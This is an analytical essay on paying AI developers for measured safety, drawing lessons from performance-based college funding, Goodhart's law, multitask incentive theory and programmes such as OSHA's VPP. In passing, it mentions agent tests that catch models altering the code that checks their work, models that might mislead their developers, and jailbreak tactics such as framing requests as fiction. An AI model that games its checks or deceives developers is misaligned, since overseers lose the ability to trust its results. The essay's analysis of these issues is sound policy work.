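# Rewarding AI developers for measured safety: lessons from outcome-based public funding

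## How outcome-based funding works and what an AI safety metric is

Outcome-based funding is public money whose amount depends on measured results rather than on need, enrolment or spending. Britain has used it to pay contractors for getting people off benefits and into work. American states call it performance-based funding (PBF) and use it to divide money among their public colleges. Legal scholars and advocacy groups now propose similar rewards for companies that develop AI systems, and a few governments have enacted some. How far the older experience applies to AI depends a good deal on what the public would be paying for, and the AI proposals differ on this more than their descriptions suggest.

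### Why a government pays for results

A state legislature that funds a college can see how many students enrol and how much the college spends, but not whether anyone phones a student who has stopped coming to class. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal pays an agent to do a task, but the two want somewhat different things and the principal cannot observe the agent's effort. The usual remedy is to pay for something the principal can observe and that effort tends to raise. *New Evidence on the Evolution and Landscape of Performance Funding* (Rosinger, Ortagus and colleagues, 2021) describes performance-based funding (PBF) in these terms, with the state as the principal, public colleges as the agents, and graduating students as the task.

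Outcome-based funding is attractive partly because the funder does not need to know how to do the job. Under "payment by results", the British version, providers are largely free to choose their own methods, according to *Outcome-based payment schemes* (2015), a review by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The idea also appeals to people who write about AI, since developers know far more than officials about what happens inside their own laboratories.

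The economic theory also gives reasons for caution. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a plain-language account of the work that won Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström the economics prize, covers the main results. In 1979, Holmström and Steven Shavell separately showed that pay should depend on every outcome that carries information about what the agent did. For example, a manager's pay should follow the firm's share price relative to similar firms, because an industry-wide boom raises the share price whatever the manager does. A related result is that less of the agent's pay should depend on the outcome when the link between effort and outcome is noisier. In 1991, Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered agents with several tasks, some hard to measure. If teachers' pay follows test scores, teachers may spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking, and a fixed salary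 can then work better than a bonus.

Britain's National Audit Office reached compatible conclusions from practice. It considers payment by results to work best where the funder can measure the result and attribute it to the provider. The funder also needs to estimate what would have happened without the programme. Otherwise, in an employment scheme, it will pay for people who would have found jobs anyway. In 2015 the office found that only a few British schemes had compared their results with such an estimate, and that government had often underestimated the costs and risks of this kind of contract.

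### Gaming, cream-skimming and Goodhart's law

Gaming means raising the measured result without improving what the funder cares about. A common form is cream-skimming, where a provider raises its results by choosing easier cases. The glossary of the GO Lab, an Oxford research centre on outcome-based contracts, lists it as "creaming" or "cherry picking". A related practice is "parking", where a provider neglects the people it thinks are least likely to succeed.

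As an example of cream-skimming, a hypothetical college admits 1,000 students a year. Of these, 600 arrive well prepared and graduate at a rate of 70%, and 400 arrive less prepared and graduate at a rate of 30%. When the state announces that it will reward a higher graduation rate, the college turns away 200 of the less prepared applicants.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Well-prepared entrants (70% graduate) | 600 | 600 |
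| Less prepared entrants (30% graduate) | 400 | 200 |
| Graduates | 420 + 120 = 540 | 420 + 60 = 480 |
| Graduation rate | 54% | 60% |

The rate rises by six points, but the college teaches no better than before, since each group graduates at its old rate, and it produces 60 fewer graduates. (The loss to the state as a whole could be smaller if some of the rejected students enrol and finish elsewhere.) A funder that looked only at the rate would pay the college more for this, while one that paid per graduate would pay it less. A funder that knew the two groups' usual rates could work out that an intake of 600 and 200 should graduate 60% of its students, and would record no improvement. The problem here therefore comes from the number the state chose to reward, although other numbers have loopholes too.

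Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once rewards depend on it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law about social indicators, with more emphasis on corruption. It holds that the more a number influences decisions, the more people will try to distort it.

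Several different mechanisms go by Goodhart's name, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four of them. The simplest needs no bad behaviour by anyone. Suppose a measured score M equals the true quality G plus random error:

M = G + error

Whoever has the highest M probably has both a high G and an error in their favor, so the winner's true quality is likely to be lower than the score. Every imperfect measure has this problem. In another variant, the relationship between M and G holds over the ordinary range but breaks down at extreme values. In a causal variant, the funder's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal.

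In the remaining variant, the adversarial one, an agent pursues its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" here, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. In their model, the agent changes a cause of the measured result that the funder had treated as fixed. The college in the example changed its mix of entrants, which the state had taken as given when it read the graduation rate as a sign of teaching.

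### The spread of performance-based funding

Public colleges in the United States traditionally received state money mainly according to how many students they enrolled. *Lessons Learned* (Li, 2018) explains the objection that this paid colleges for filling seats, with no consequence if the students then dropped out. Li cites federal figures showing that 59% of students seeking a bachelor's degree finished within six years, and 29% of those on associate degree and certificate programmes finished within three. Performance-based funding (PBF) formulas therefore count outcomes such as degrees awarded, credits completed, students who stay on from one year to the next and, less often, graduates who find jobs.

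*Performance incentives and public college accountability in the United States* (Bogue and Johnson, 2010) describes Tennessee's programme, which began in 1979, as the first and longest-standing of its kind. It paid colleges a bonus on top of their normal funding. Other states followed, but often dropped their programmes and later brought them back. Researchers disagreed about which states had performance-based funding in which years, so Rosinger and colleagues spent nearly four years going through more than 2,000 budgets, statutes and reports. They counted a system as funded only if the state used it to allocate money based on past student outcomes. By this definition, 5 states had funded systems in 1997, 10 in 2010, 25 in 2015 and 32 in 2020. In 2020 these systems distributed about $6.1 billion, roughly 9% of state general funds for public colleges.

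The national total combines very different policies. The share of a college's state money that depends on results was 100% in North Dakota in 2020 and less than 2% in Arkansas, Illinois and several other states. In the median state with a funded system, it was about 7%. Some formulas put existing money at risk, while others, like Tennessee's original programme, only add a bonus. In about a fifth of the years in which a state had a PBF policy for its four-year colleges, no funding depended on it. Rosinger and colleagues call PBF "a relatively weak policy lever in most states", which matters when interpreting the mostly disappointing results of studies of its effects.

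The sums have since grown to about $9.5 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the *Performance-Based Funding Report* from SHEEO, the association of state higher education executives. That is 13.3% of state operating support for two-year colleges and 9.0% for four-year ones. Two states, Texas and Colorado, account for about 70% of the increase since 2020. Texas moved most of its two-year college funding onto a performance formula, while Colorado started from zero because it had suspended its formula in 2020. Louisiana and Oklahoma set their formulas aside in 2025 because of budget cuts or freezes.

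### What an AI safety metric is

An AI safety metric is a number intended to measure how safely an AI system behaves. Most come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks that researchers give to many systems to compare them.

The most familiar metric is probably the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. To measure it, a tester sends the model a fixed list of such requests, for instance for help with a violent attack, and a person or a second model marks each reply as a refusal or not. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, refused 97.8% of requests in the self-harm category and 80.6% in the violence and extremism category on one benchmark.

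An attack success rate comes from a more hostile test, in which the tester tries to get around the model's refusals, for example by wrapping a harmful request in fiction or rewording it many times. The rate is the share of attempts that produce the harmful answer, so lower is better. Other tests are for models that act as agents, carrying out long tasks with access to files and software. These tests can count how often the model cheats, for example by altering the program that checks its work instead of doing the work.

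Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions like these. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. A proportion is convenient for anyone writing a funding formula because it looks much like a graduation rate. But a degree is at least part of what a state wants from its colleges, whereas a refusal in a test matters only as a sign of what the model will do with real users, and how well it predicts that is an open question.

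### What a reward for AI safety can depend on

Three kinds of reward are under discussion. A contract preference gives developers that meet a safety condition an advantage when government agencies buy AI systems. Liability relief, usually in the form of a safe harbour, shields developers from some legal claims if they meet stated conditions. The government pays them nothing, but the protection is worth money because it lowers the damages they can expect to pay. A tax credit lowers taxes for developers that do safety work or for customers that buy certified products.

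Any of these could depend on several different things, described below starting with those furthest from safety.

A tax credit can be conditional on spending. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued for this type of credit in *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025). Companies would get back 25% of what they invest in AI security research and responsible development if they spent more on security research than in the year before, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also propose a credit for safety research in *Racing to Safety*. A company can earn this kind of credit even if its research turns out to be useless, just as a college funded by enrolment gets its money whether or not the students graduate.

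A reward can also depend on disclosure. The ARI proposal does this in part, because companies would have to publish their research findings to qualify. A government could similarly reward a developer for publishing its test results or reporting accidents. A developer with poor results would then still earn the reward if it disclosed them, which may be what the government wants if it mainly lacks information.

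The next option is verified practice, where someone outside the company confirms that it takes certain steps, such as testing each model before release or guarding it against theft. In one version, this is done by independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check AI systems against safety criteria. The college equivalent would be paying colleges for having enough student advisers, regardless of how many students graduate. IVOs could also look at the AI systems' test scores, and the reward would then depend partly on measured behaviour.

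Measured behaviour in tests is the closest parallel to PBF. The developer would qualify by, for example, reaching a given refusal rate or keeping the success rate of attacks below a ceiling. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) suggests a tax reduction for customers of AI services that pass a safety certification, which would cover properties such as robustness to hostile inputs. Certifying that would seem to require tests and a pass mark. The article also proposes priority in federal procurement for firms "demonstrating safety leadership", but does not specify whether a firm would demonstrate it through scores, good practices or a research budget.

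Finally, a reward can depend on whether harm occurs once people are using the system. This is what the public ultimately cares about, and ordinary liability law already makes companies pay for some of the damage they cause. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also propose taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers, which would be an example of this approach if "unsafe" meant having caused actual harm. But harm is a poor basis for regular payments under both of the British auditors' conditions, because the worst harms are rare and several companies may have contributed to any one of them. Suppose one developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster and another has a 0.2% chance. Neither is likely to cause one in a given year, so a bonus for disaster-free years would most likely pay them the same.

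As the thing being rewarded moves from spending towards harm, it gets closer to what the government wants, but it usually also gets harder to measure and harder for the developer to control. This is probably why many proposals that their supporters describe as rewarding safety would pay for spending, disclosure or verified practice. Evidence about colleges that gamed their graduation rates applies most directly to rewards for test scores. A company can game a spending credit differently, by relabelling ordinary product research as safety research. Arbel regards the difficulty of telling the two apart as the most serious objection to such subsidies.

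## The case for rewarding AI developers on measured safety

Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, make the fullest case for paying AI developers to be safe, and they base it on a market failure. They write that developers spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar spent on safety. They think this persists because a developer keeps the profits from a more powerful model while society as a whole bears the worst risks, such as malicious use or loss of human control. They called this the "social misalignment problem" in an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025).

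Safety research also benefits others besides the developer that pays for it. If a laboratory publishes a better way to inspect how a model reasons, its competitors can use the method for free. Arbel adds that a company that sees safety as a selling point has a reason to keep such discoveries secret, even when the public would gain from their release. Subsidies are the standard economic remedy when work benefits others in this way.

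Proponents doubt that voluntary promises can fill the gap, and their main example is OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured. According to Arbel, the team got 1% to 2%. ARI notes that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

### Why rewards rather than mandates

Arbel, whose essay calls this family of rewards "catalytic regulation", writes that American policymakers see AI largely as a race with China, and that the industry has persuaded many of them that safety rules would slow the American side down. A tax credit or a procurement preference restricts nobody, so a senator can present it as an investment in American leadership. ARI relied on similar reasoning when it pitched its credit to Republicans for their 2025 budget package, as Axios reported.

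In September 2026, five months after Arbel wrote, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But the accord is voluntary and has no penalties (Gan 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*), so it does little to refute the claim that binding rules are hard to pass.

In the economic argument, a credit is meant to influence how a developer uses its next dollar or cluster of chips, and which team a research director gives the next group of engineers. Arbel does not expect a credit to compete with the total budgets of the leading developers, which are not short of money.

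Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a spare cluster that costs $100 million a year to run. It expects the cluster to bring in $130 million if used for capability research and $110 million if used for safety research. A 25% credit on the cost of safety research would raise the return from safety research to $135 million, making it the more profitable choice. If the developer expected $200 million from capability research, the same credit would not change its choice. We can't infer which case is more common from the huge gap in total spending, because the choice depends on the return from the last cluster rather than the average one. Neither Arbel's essay nor ARI's memo estimates that return.

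Arbel makes two further arguments that do not depend on the size of the credit. The first is that nobody yet knows what a good safety mandate would require. Rewards could pay for the research and testing methods that a later mandate would need, and courts could treat the practices that emerge as the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases. The second is that rewards would strengthen the people inside each company who already care about safety, and so affect what staff do when no regulator is watching. Arbel cites the American nuclear industry, which set up its own body to spread safety norms after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, before regulators had codified them. The argument is plausible, but the nuclear industry acted after a serious accident and without a tax credit.

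### The historical models

Arbel takes four American programmes as models. Two are tax incentives, and two mainly offer recognition.

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases, which they had neglected because so few patients would buy the drugs. Hundreds of such drugs won approval in the following decades. Arbel interprets the credit as solving a problem of allocation, since the companies already had plenty of money, and sees the same problem in AI safety. However, the Act also gave successful companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the approvals can't be attributed to the credit alone. Eyal, who co-wrote the proposal and also publishes as Eyal-Cohen, may think that the incentives overpaid companies. Eyal's CV (2026) lists an article in progress called "Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall".

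AI safety research also lacks an endpoint that the state can observe, such as a drug's approval. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed the 2025 draft, reports that its authors accept this. They would start by rewarding broad categories of spending that an auditor can verify, such as testing against hostile inputs, and refine the categories as the field matures. They argue that waiting for perfect metrics would only favour capability research. They would also take the benefit back if a company's system later failed badly. So the proposal would at first pay for measured spending, and measured safety would count through the credit for customers and the clawback.

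The customer credit is modeled on tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances, cars and buildings. Arbel writes that Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers redesigned products to qualify for these breaks, which spread American standards abroad without a treaty, but the essay gives no figures. The United States also sets compulsory minimum efficiency standards for many appliances, which probably prompted some of the redesign. An appliance's electricity use is also much easier to measure than an AI model's resistance to deception.

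#### The Baldrige Award

The Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which Congress created in 1987, carries no cash prize. Arbel cites an estimate that its benefits exceed its costs by roughly 820 to 1 and attributes the gains mainly to improvements firms made to gain recognition.

The figure comes from *Economic Evaluation of the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program* (Link and Scott, 2011). Link and Scott surveyed the 273 organisations that had applied for the award from 2007 to 2010, and 45 of them (16.5%) replied. They asked each organisation how much it would have spent to become equally well run if the Baldrige criteria, a published set of guidelines for good management, had not existed. They also asked how much value its customers and its own earnings would still have lost. Respondents answered the second question by ticking a percentage of annual sales, and the lowest box above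 zero was 5% to 10%.

| Benefits counted | Benefit per $1 of cost, 45 respondents | Scaled up to all 273 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Spending avoided | $1.30 | $3 |
| Plus gains to customers | $46 | $107 |
| Plus gains to the organisations' earnings | $351 | $820 |

More than 99% of the estimated benefit thus comes from the hypothetical questions about percentages of sales. Self-selection could account for much of that benefit, because organisations that apply for a quality award are probably improving already, and those that felt they had gained most were probably the most willing to fill in the survey. The right-hand column assumes that the 228 organisations that did not reply gained just as much relative to their sales.

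Link and Scott consider their estimate conservative because it compares the programme's whole cost with the benefits to applicants alone, though many other firms also use the criteria. They declined to extend the larger gains to the rest of the economy because applicants are not typical. NIST, which runs the award, has been less careful. Its *Baldrige Program Impacts* presents 820 to 1 as the ratio of benefits "for the U.S. economy". A more basic problem for Arbel's purpose is that Link and Scott asked about a world without the criteria, so their survey cannot separate the value of a medal from that of a good management guide.

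#### OSHA's voluntary programme

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, recognises worksites with exemplary safety systems under its Voluntary Protection Programs. Arbel describes the reward as a flag and a listing on OSHA's website, but participants also get the more tangible benefit of exemption from routine inspections. Arbel says that participants have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages.

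OSHA officials gave Congress's audit office, the GAO, the 50% figure as the best measure of the programme's performance. But worksites need a below-average injury rate to join, according to the GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). In an industry where half the worksites have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half have 6, the average is 4. A programme that admitted only the safer half could report injury rates 50% below average without having prevented any injuries. OSHA had never compared participants with similar worksites outside the programme, which is the obvious way to find out how much of the difference comes from selection.

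The auditors also doubted the reported injury rates. At 35% of the sampled worksites with usable data, the reported rate differed from the one OSHA noted on its own visit. One site reported no injuries when the true rate was 1.7 per 100 workers. Another stayed in the top tier after a death that led to ten violations, seven of them serious. Little had improved by the next audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013), which found that 13% of participants had above-average injury rates or safety citations. In a sample that the auditors chose by judgment, 60% of reported rates were off by more than half, according to ISHN's *OSHA doesn't have sufficient control over VPP program*. OSHA replied that most participants had exemplary systems.

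The programme may well help prevent injuries, and none of this shows otherwise. But of Arbel's four models, it is the closest to a reward for a self-reported safety metric, and its record is a reason to worry about such rewards.

### Letting private verifiers choose the tests

Other proponents argue that officials cannot write good technical rules for a technology that changes every few months, but can say which outcomes they want and let others work out how to check for them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this idea as "regulatory markets". The government would license several private regulators, each company would have to choose one, and the regulators would compete on cost and on the quality of their methods.

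*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adapts the idea into a voluntary scheme in which developers that pass a private body's yearly audits gain protection from some lawsuits. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes a similar model, the IVO. A public commission would license the private bodies but set few rules about how they test. Ball deliberately leaves the methods open because AI may soon make new kinds of monitoring possible, which a single regulator would be slow to discover.

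Ball's version puts less weight on outcomes than Hadfield's. The private bodies would begin by writing technical standards and checking developers against them. Once there was data, lawmakers could set numerical targets, for example for the number of incidents of injury or property damage involving models from the companies a body oversees. This order seems sensible because serious incidents are rare, but it means that for some years nobody would judge the private bodies by results.

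Developers may pick the most lenient verifier. Ball's safeguard is to let the commission revoke a verifier's licence, which removes legal protection from all its clients. If companies A and B both choose a verifier known to be lax, and B's models cause a major harm, A can lose its protection along with B. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid lax verifiers and the careless companies that use them. Ball calls this "a blunt instrument". A commission might hesitate to use it against a verifier with many blameless clients, and it works only after something has gone wrong.

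### Subsidies in economic models

Two recent models test whether developers underinvest in safety and whether public money would help. Their results are rather different because they describe different kinds of competition.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers ordinary commercial accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. One AI provider sells access to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee, decides how much extra safety training to do itself, and finally decides how much to sell. The firms, not the provider, pay for accidents. A firm's cost per unit sold is

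cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety training and k is the firm's own, both counted in training examples. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general training carries over to the firm's task, b is the cost of having too little training, and β is how quickly more training reduces accidents.

The provider's training benefits every firm, and safer models let the provider charge higher fees. But it pays the whole cost of the training and, because it has to bargain, captures only part of the gain. If subscription fees are flat, ρ = 0.5 and the provider captures half the gain, the formulas imply that it does about a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's total profit, as long as the firms still do some training of their own. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but one-to-one bargaining gives them no way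 to pay for it together.

Paying the provider does not necessarily make the product safer. Each firm wants a certain total level of safety and tops up whatever the provider supplies. If a subsidy leads the provider to do more, the firms do correspondingly less and total safety stays the same, although the industry may reach it more cheaply. A subsidy to the provider raises total safety only if the firms have already stopped training. Otherwise, the government would have to subsidise the firms to raise it. This matters for proposals to send the money to the big developers.

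In Tsoy's model, minimum safety levels with audits, or higher fines for accidents, can also raise safety investment. They need no subsidy budget, but they cut profits, so strict rules may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits at public expense. Tsoy omits catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, which rules out gaming.

The other model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), deals with catastrophe. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. The first to reach AGI wins a large prize, while a disaster hurts everyone, whoever causes it. With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a certain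 number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, because dropping out would not protect them from a disaster caused by a rival.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on the number of firms. More resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, but make it more dangerous above the same threshold. A safety credit differs from a plain gift of resources because it also makes safety work cheaper. But the credit also frees up money, and in a crowded race a developer might spend part of it on speed. University of Chicago Harris School (2026) quotes Dziuda recommending limits on the number of competitors combined with support for those that remain. The model also gives some support for a cautious public project, which could lead private firms to slow down.

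In Gan's race model, a shift towards safety research alone leaves most of the risk of catastrophe in place. The model has three laboratories that each put 5% of their computing power into safety, and it takes its initial 75% chance of catastrophe from another group's scenario. Raising every laboratory's safety share to 25%, a larger increase than most advocates of a tax credit would promise, lowers the chance to 53.6%. A shared limit on the pace of research lowers it to 4.1%. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts, and they depend on the assumption that extra safety research has steeply diminishing returns.

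### The proponents' answers on gaming

Arbel has three replies to the objection that companies would game the rewards, apart from the audits in the companion article.

One argument that developers would not game a safety subsidy is that the sums are too modest. On this view, developers already have every incentive to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a small subsidy would be "economically irrational". That is reasonable for elaborate schemes, but relabelling a project on a tax form costs little and may be worthwhile even for a small credit. A credit too small to be worth gaming may also be too small to change how developers allocate their next computing cluster. American colleges are a directly relevant case, because in most states only a small share of their funding depended on results.

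Arbel also expects companies to show restraint because they fear for their reputations. That depends on whether outsiders can catch those that don't, which in turn depends on who measures safety and what access the evaluators have.

Arbel's boldest reply is that prestige, unlike a tax credit, "cannot be reliably fabricated". Arbel proposes a presidential medal and a public safety leaderboard, and argues that no laboratory could keep faking the technical achievement needed to top the leaderboard. That would hold if a high place required safer systems, but Arbel concedes elsewhere in the essay that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a laboratory could climb the leaderboard honestly without doing any safety work. Worksites that had misreported their injuries also flew OSHA's flag, one of Arbel's two examples of prestige as an incentive.

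## The case against paying for scores, and what critics propose instead

Arbel's replies concern whether AI companies would cheat. The main economic objection to paying for scores applies even to companies that wouldn't, because a reward also changes which honest work they do. The alternatives proposed for AI are mandatory audits, liability for harm, and rewards for good practice regardless of scores, though most of their supporters came to favor them for reasons other than this objection.

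### Pay directs attention

Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) sets out the theory behind the earlier example of teachers paid for test scores. In their model, pay affects how people divide their attention among their duties as well as how hard they work. If two tasks compete for the same hours, a larger reward for one discourages work on the other, because each hour spent on the other means giving up more pay. The case for rewarding a task therefore weakens as the competing tasks get harder to measure. If those tasks cannot be measured at all, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure the first task perfectly.

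A tester can easily count a model's refusals, but it is much harder to measure whether the model would mislead its developer when it had something to gain. A government that paid for refusals could therefore draw researchers away from studying deception, even if none of them did anything improper.

The economist George Baker, in papers from 1992 and 2002, developed a related version with only one measure, which responds to useless actions as well as useful ones. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) calls the useless actions "manipulation" and gives the bank Wells Fargo as an example. The bank rewarded branch managers for selling extra products to customers and measured their performance daily. As the sales goals tightened, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million but cost it $185 million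 in penalties, and the damage to its reputation was much greater.

### The best rate of pay for an imperfect score

Baker's version has a simple solution, which Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, derives. To apply it to AI, suppose a developer can do two kinds of work. Let a₁ be the amount of real safety work, and a₂ the amount of work aimed at the score, such as training the model on questions that resemble the test. Then

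value to the public = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

score = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

cost to the developer = ½a₁² + ½a₂²

Here f₁ and f₂ are the values of one unit of each kind of work, and g₁ and g₂ are the amounts that unit adds to the score. The squares mean that each extra unit of work costs more than the last.

The government pays b for each point of score. An extra unit of real safety work earns the developer bg₁ and costs it a₁, so it continues until a₁ = bg₁. By the same reasoning, a₂ = bg₂. Substituting these into value minus cost gives

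net gain = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

where f·g = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ and |g|² = g₁² + g₂². The net gain is highest where its derivative, f·g − b|g|², equals zero, so the best rate is

b = f·g / |g|²

This rate is low if the score is easy to move, or if the work that moves it is mostly not the work that the public values. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows how much of the attainable gain such a reward captures, meaning the gain if the government could pay for value directly:

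share captured = (f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²)

The share is 1 if the score credits each kind of work in proportion to its worth, and 0 if the score leads only to worthless work.

Suppose that f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2), so the second kind of work is worth nothing but adds twice as much to the score as real safety work does. Then f·g = 1 and |g|² = 5, so the best rate is 0.2 and the reward achieves a fifth of the attainable gain.

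| Reward per point (b) | Real safety work | Score-only work | Score | Value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 (best rate) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Paying for value directly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Any reward rate above 0.4 is worse than no reward. At every rate, score-only work accounts for four-fifths of the score. The government could not detect that share from the score alone, because at the best rate the developer scores 1, the same score it would get by doing the ideal amount of real work and no score-only work.

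The net gain leaves out the payment because it only moves money from the government to the developer. An employer can offset a bonus by lowering the base salary, and a state can similarly cut a college's base grant. AI developers generally have no base grant to cut, so in the example the public would pay 0.2 for safety work worth 0.2, and the developer would keep the whole net gain.

As Gibbons explains, Baker also used the model to show that, contrary to a common belief, a high correlation with the goal is not enough to make a measure worth paying for. A firm's earnings and share price may both rise and fall with the business cycle, yet paying managers for earnings can lead them to neglect the long run. Similarly, a benchmark might accurately rank today's models by how safely they behave with real users and still be a bad basis for payment, if developers have an easier way to raise the score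 than making their models safer.

The formula assumes that neither kind of work affects the cost of the other. Gibbons notes that this rules out competition for the agent's attention, and Budde gives a more general version that allows for it. In the example, suppose each unit of one kind of work raises the marginal cost of the other by half a unit, because both need the same engineers. The reward then produces no real safety work, and the best rate is zero. If each unit instead lowers that cost by half a unit, perhaps because tools built for the test are also useful in research, the share captured rises from 20% to 57%. So the seriousness of the problem for a given benchmark can't be determined from the theory alone.

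In the model, each point earns the same payment, but a safety certificate would be all or nothing, which creates another problem. A developer just short of the pass mark would have a strong reason to gain the last few points by any means, while one well above it would earn no further reward for improving. Division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz faced a similar threshold, since they got bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. Gibbons reports that they produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying early for services.

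### Why a government can't simply pay less

The usual advice from this theory is to keep rewards for measured results small or zero. Holmström's lecture describes two ways to encourage work that is hard to measure. One is to pay for it even if the measure is poor, and the other is to pay less for the work that competes with it. The second suits a school system, which decides what its teachers earn for everything they do. But customers and investors set the enormous rewards for AI capability. If the government pays nothing for safety, developers are more like teachers who still get a large test-score bonus from someone else than teachers on a fixed salary. The theory is therefore a better argument against paying for scores that measure safety poorly than for leaving developers alone.

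Holmström and Milgrom also regard constraints on workers as substitutes for performance pay, and observe that organisations use them extensively where performance is hard to assess. A salesperson on commission can have some freedom to run personal errands during working hours, because the commission gives them a reason to return to selling, while a bureaucrat on a fixed wage needs stricter rules. Chaigneau (2026) adds that firms do best to hire managers who already care about the poorly measured side of the job. A government can't choose an AI company's managers, but it can impose constraints, so the same theory gives some support to mandates.

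### Building capacity instead

Nicholas Hillman, who co-wrote several evaluations of PBF, argues against it in a report for The Century Foundation, an American think tank. He thinks paying for results works where tasks are simple and routine, goals are unambiguous and workers directly control the outcome. The standard example is a company that installs car windshields, where output rose after it replaced salaries with pay per windshield. Producing a graduate takes many teachers and advisers as well as the student, and each person's contribution is hard to isolate. Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon found in 1938 that even fire departments were difficult to judge by results, because some fires are much harder to put out than others and firefighters spend most of their time preparing for fires that have not happened. AI safety problems also vary in difficulty, and much of the work is preparation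 for events that have not happened.

Hillman's other main objection is that colleges with few resources struggle to meet their targets and then lose funding they need to improve. Hillman compares PBF to merit scholarships, which mostly go to students who would have done well anyway. The comparison holds only if PBF itself achieved little, as most of the evaluations Hillman lists suggest. Hillman argues that states should instead build up the poorest colleges and distribute money according to need, since funding per student is one of the strongest predictors of graduation.

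Hillman's objections apply unevenly to AI developers. A developer has more control over its model than a college has over its students, who may leave for reasons no adviser can fix. But safety is a much less clear goal than a degree. The argument about poverty hardly applies because, as Arbel accepts, the leading developers are not short of money. An unconditional grant to build their capacity would mostly be a gift, and in the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it could make a crowded race more dangerous.

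Need-based funding makes more sense for the people who check the developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have lacked money, capacity and information, and that developers have given them very little time for tests. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations and so have a stake in this claim, but public money would probably make a bigger difference to evaluators than to developers. It could also pay for government testing or university research. Better evaluation alone would not give developers a reason to act on the findings.

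### Mandatory testing and audits

A government can require tests and audits instead of paying for good results. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add a more demanding check for the biggest companies. In its July 2026 text, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that they followed it. A company can faithfully follow a weak plan, so developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The IVO would report at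 least every six months. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its remaining catastrophic risk, so the IVO's judgment would depend heavily on estimates.

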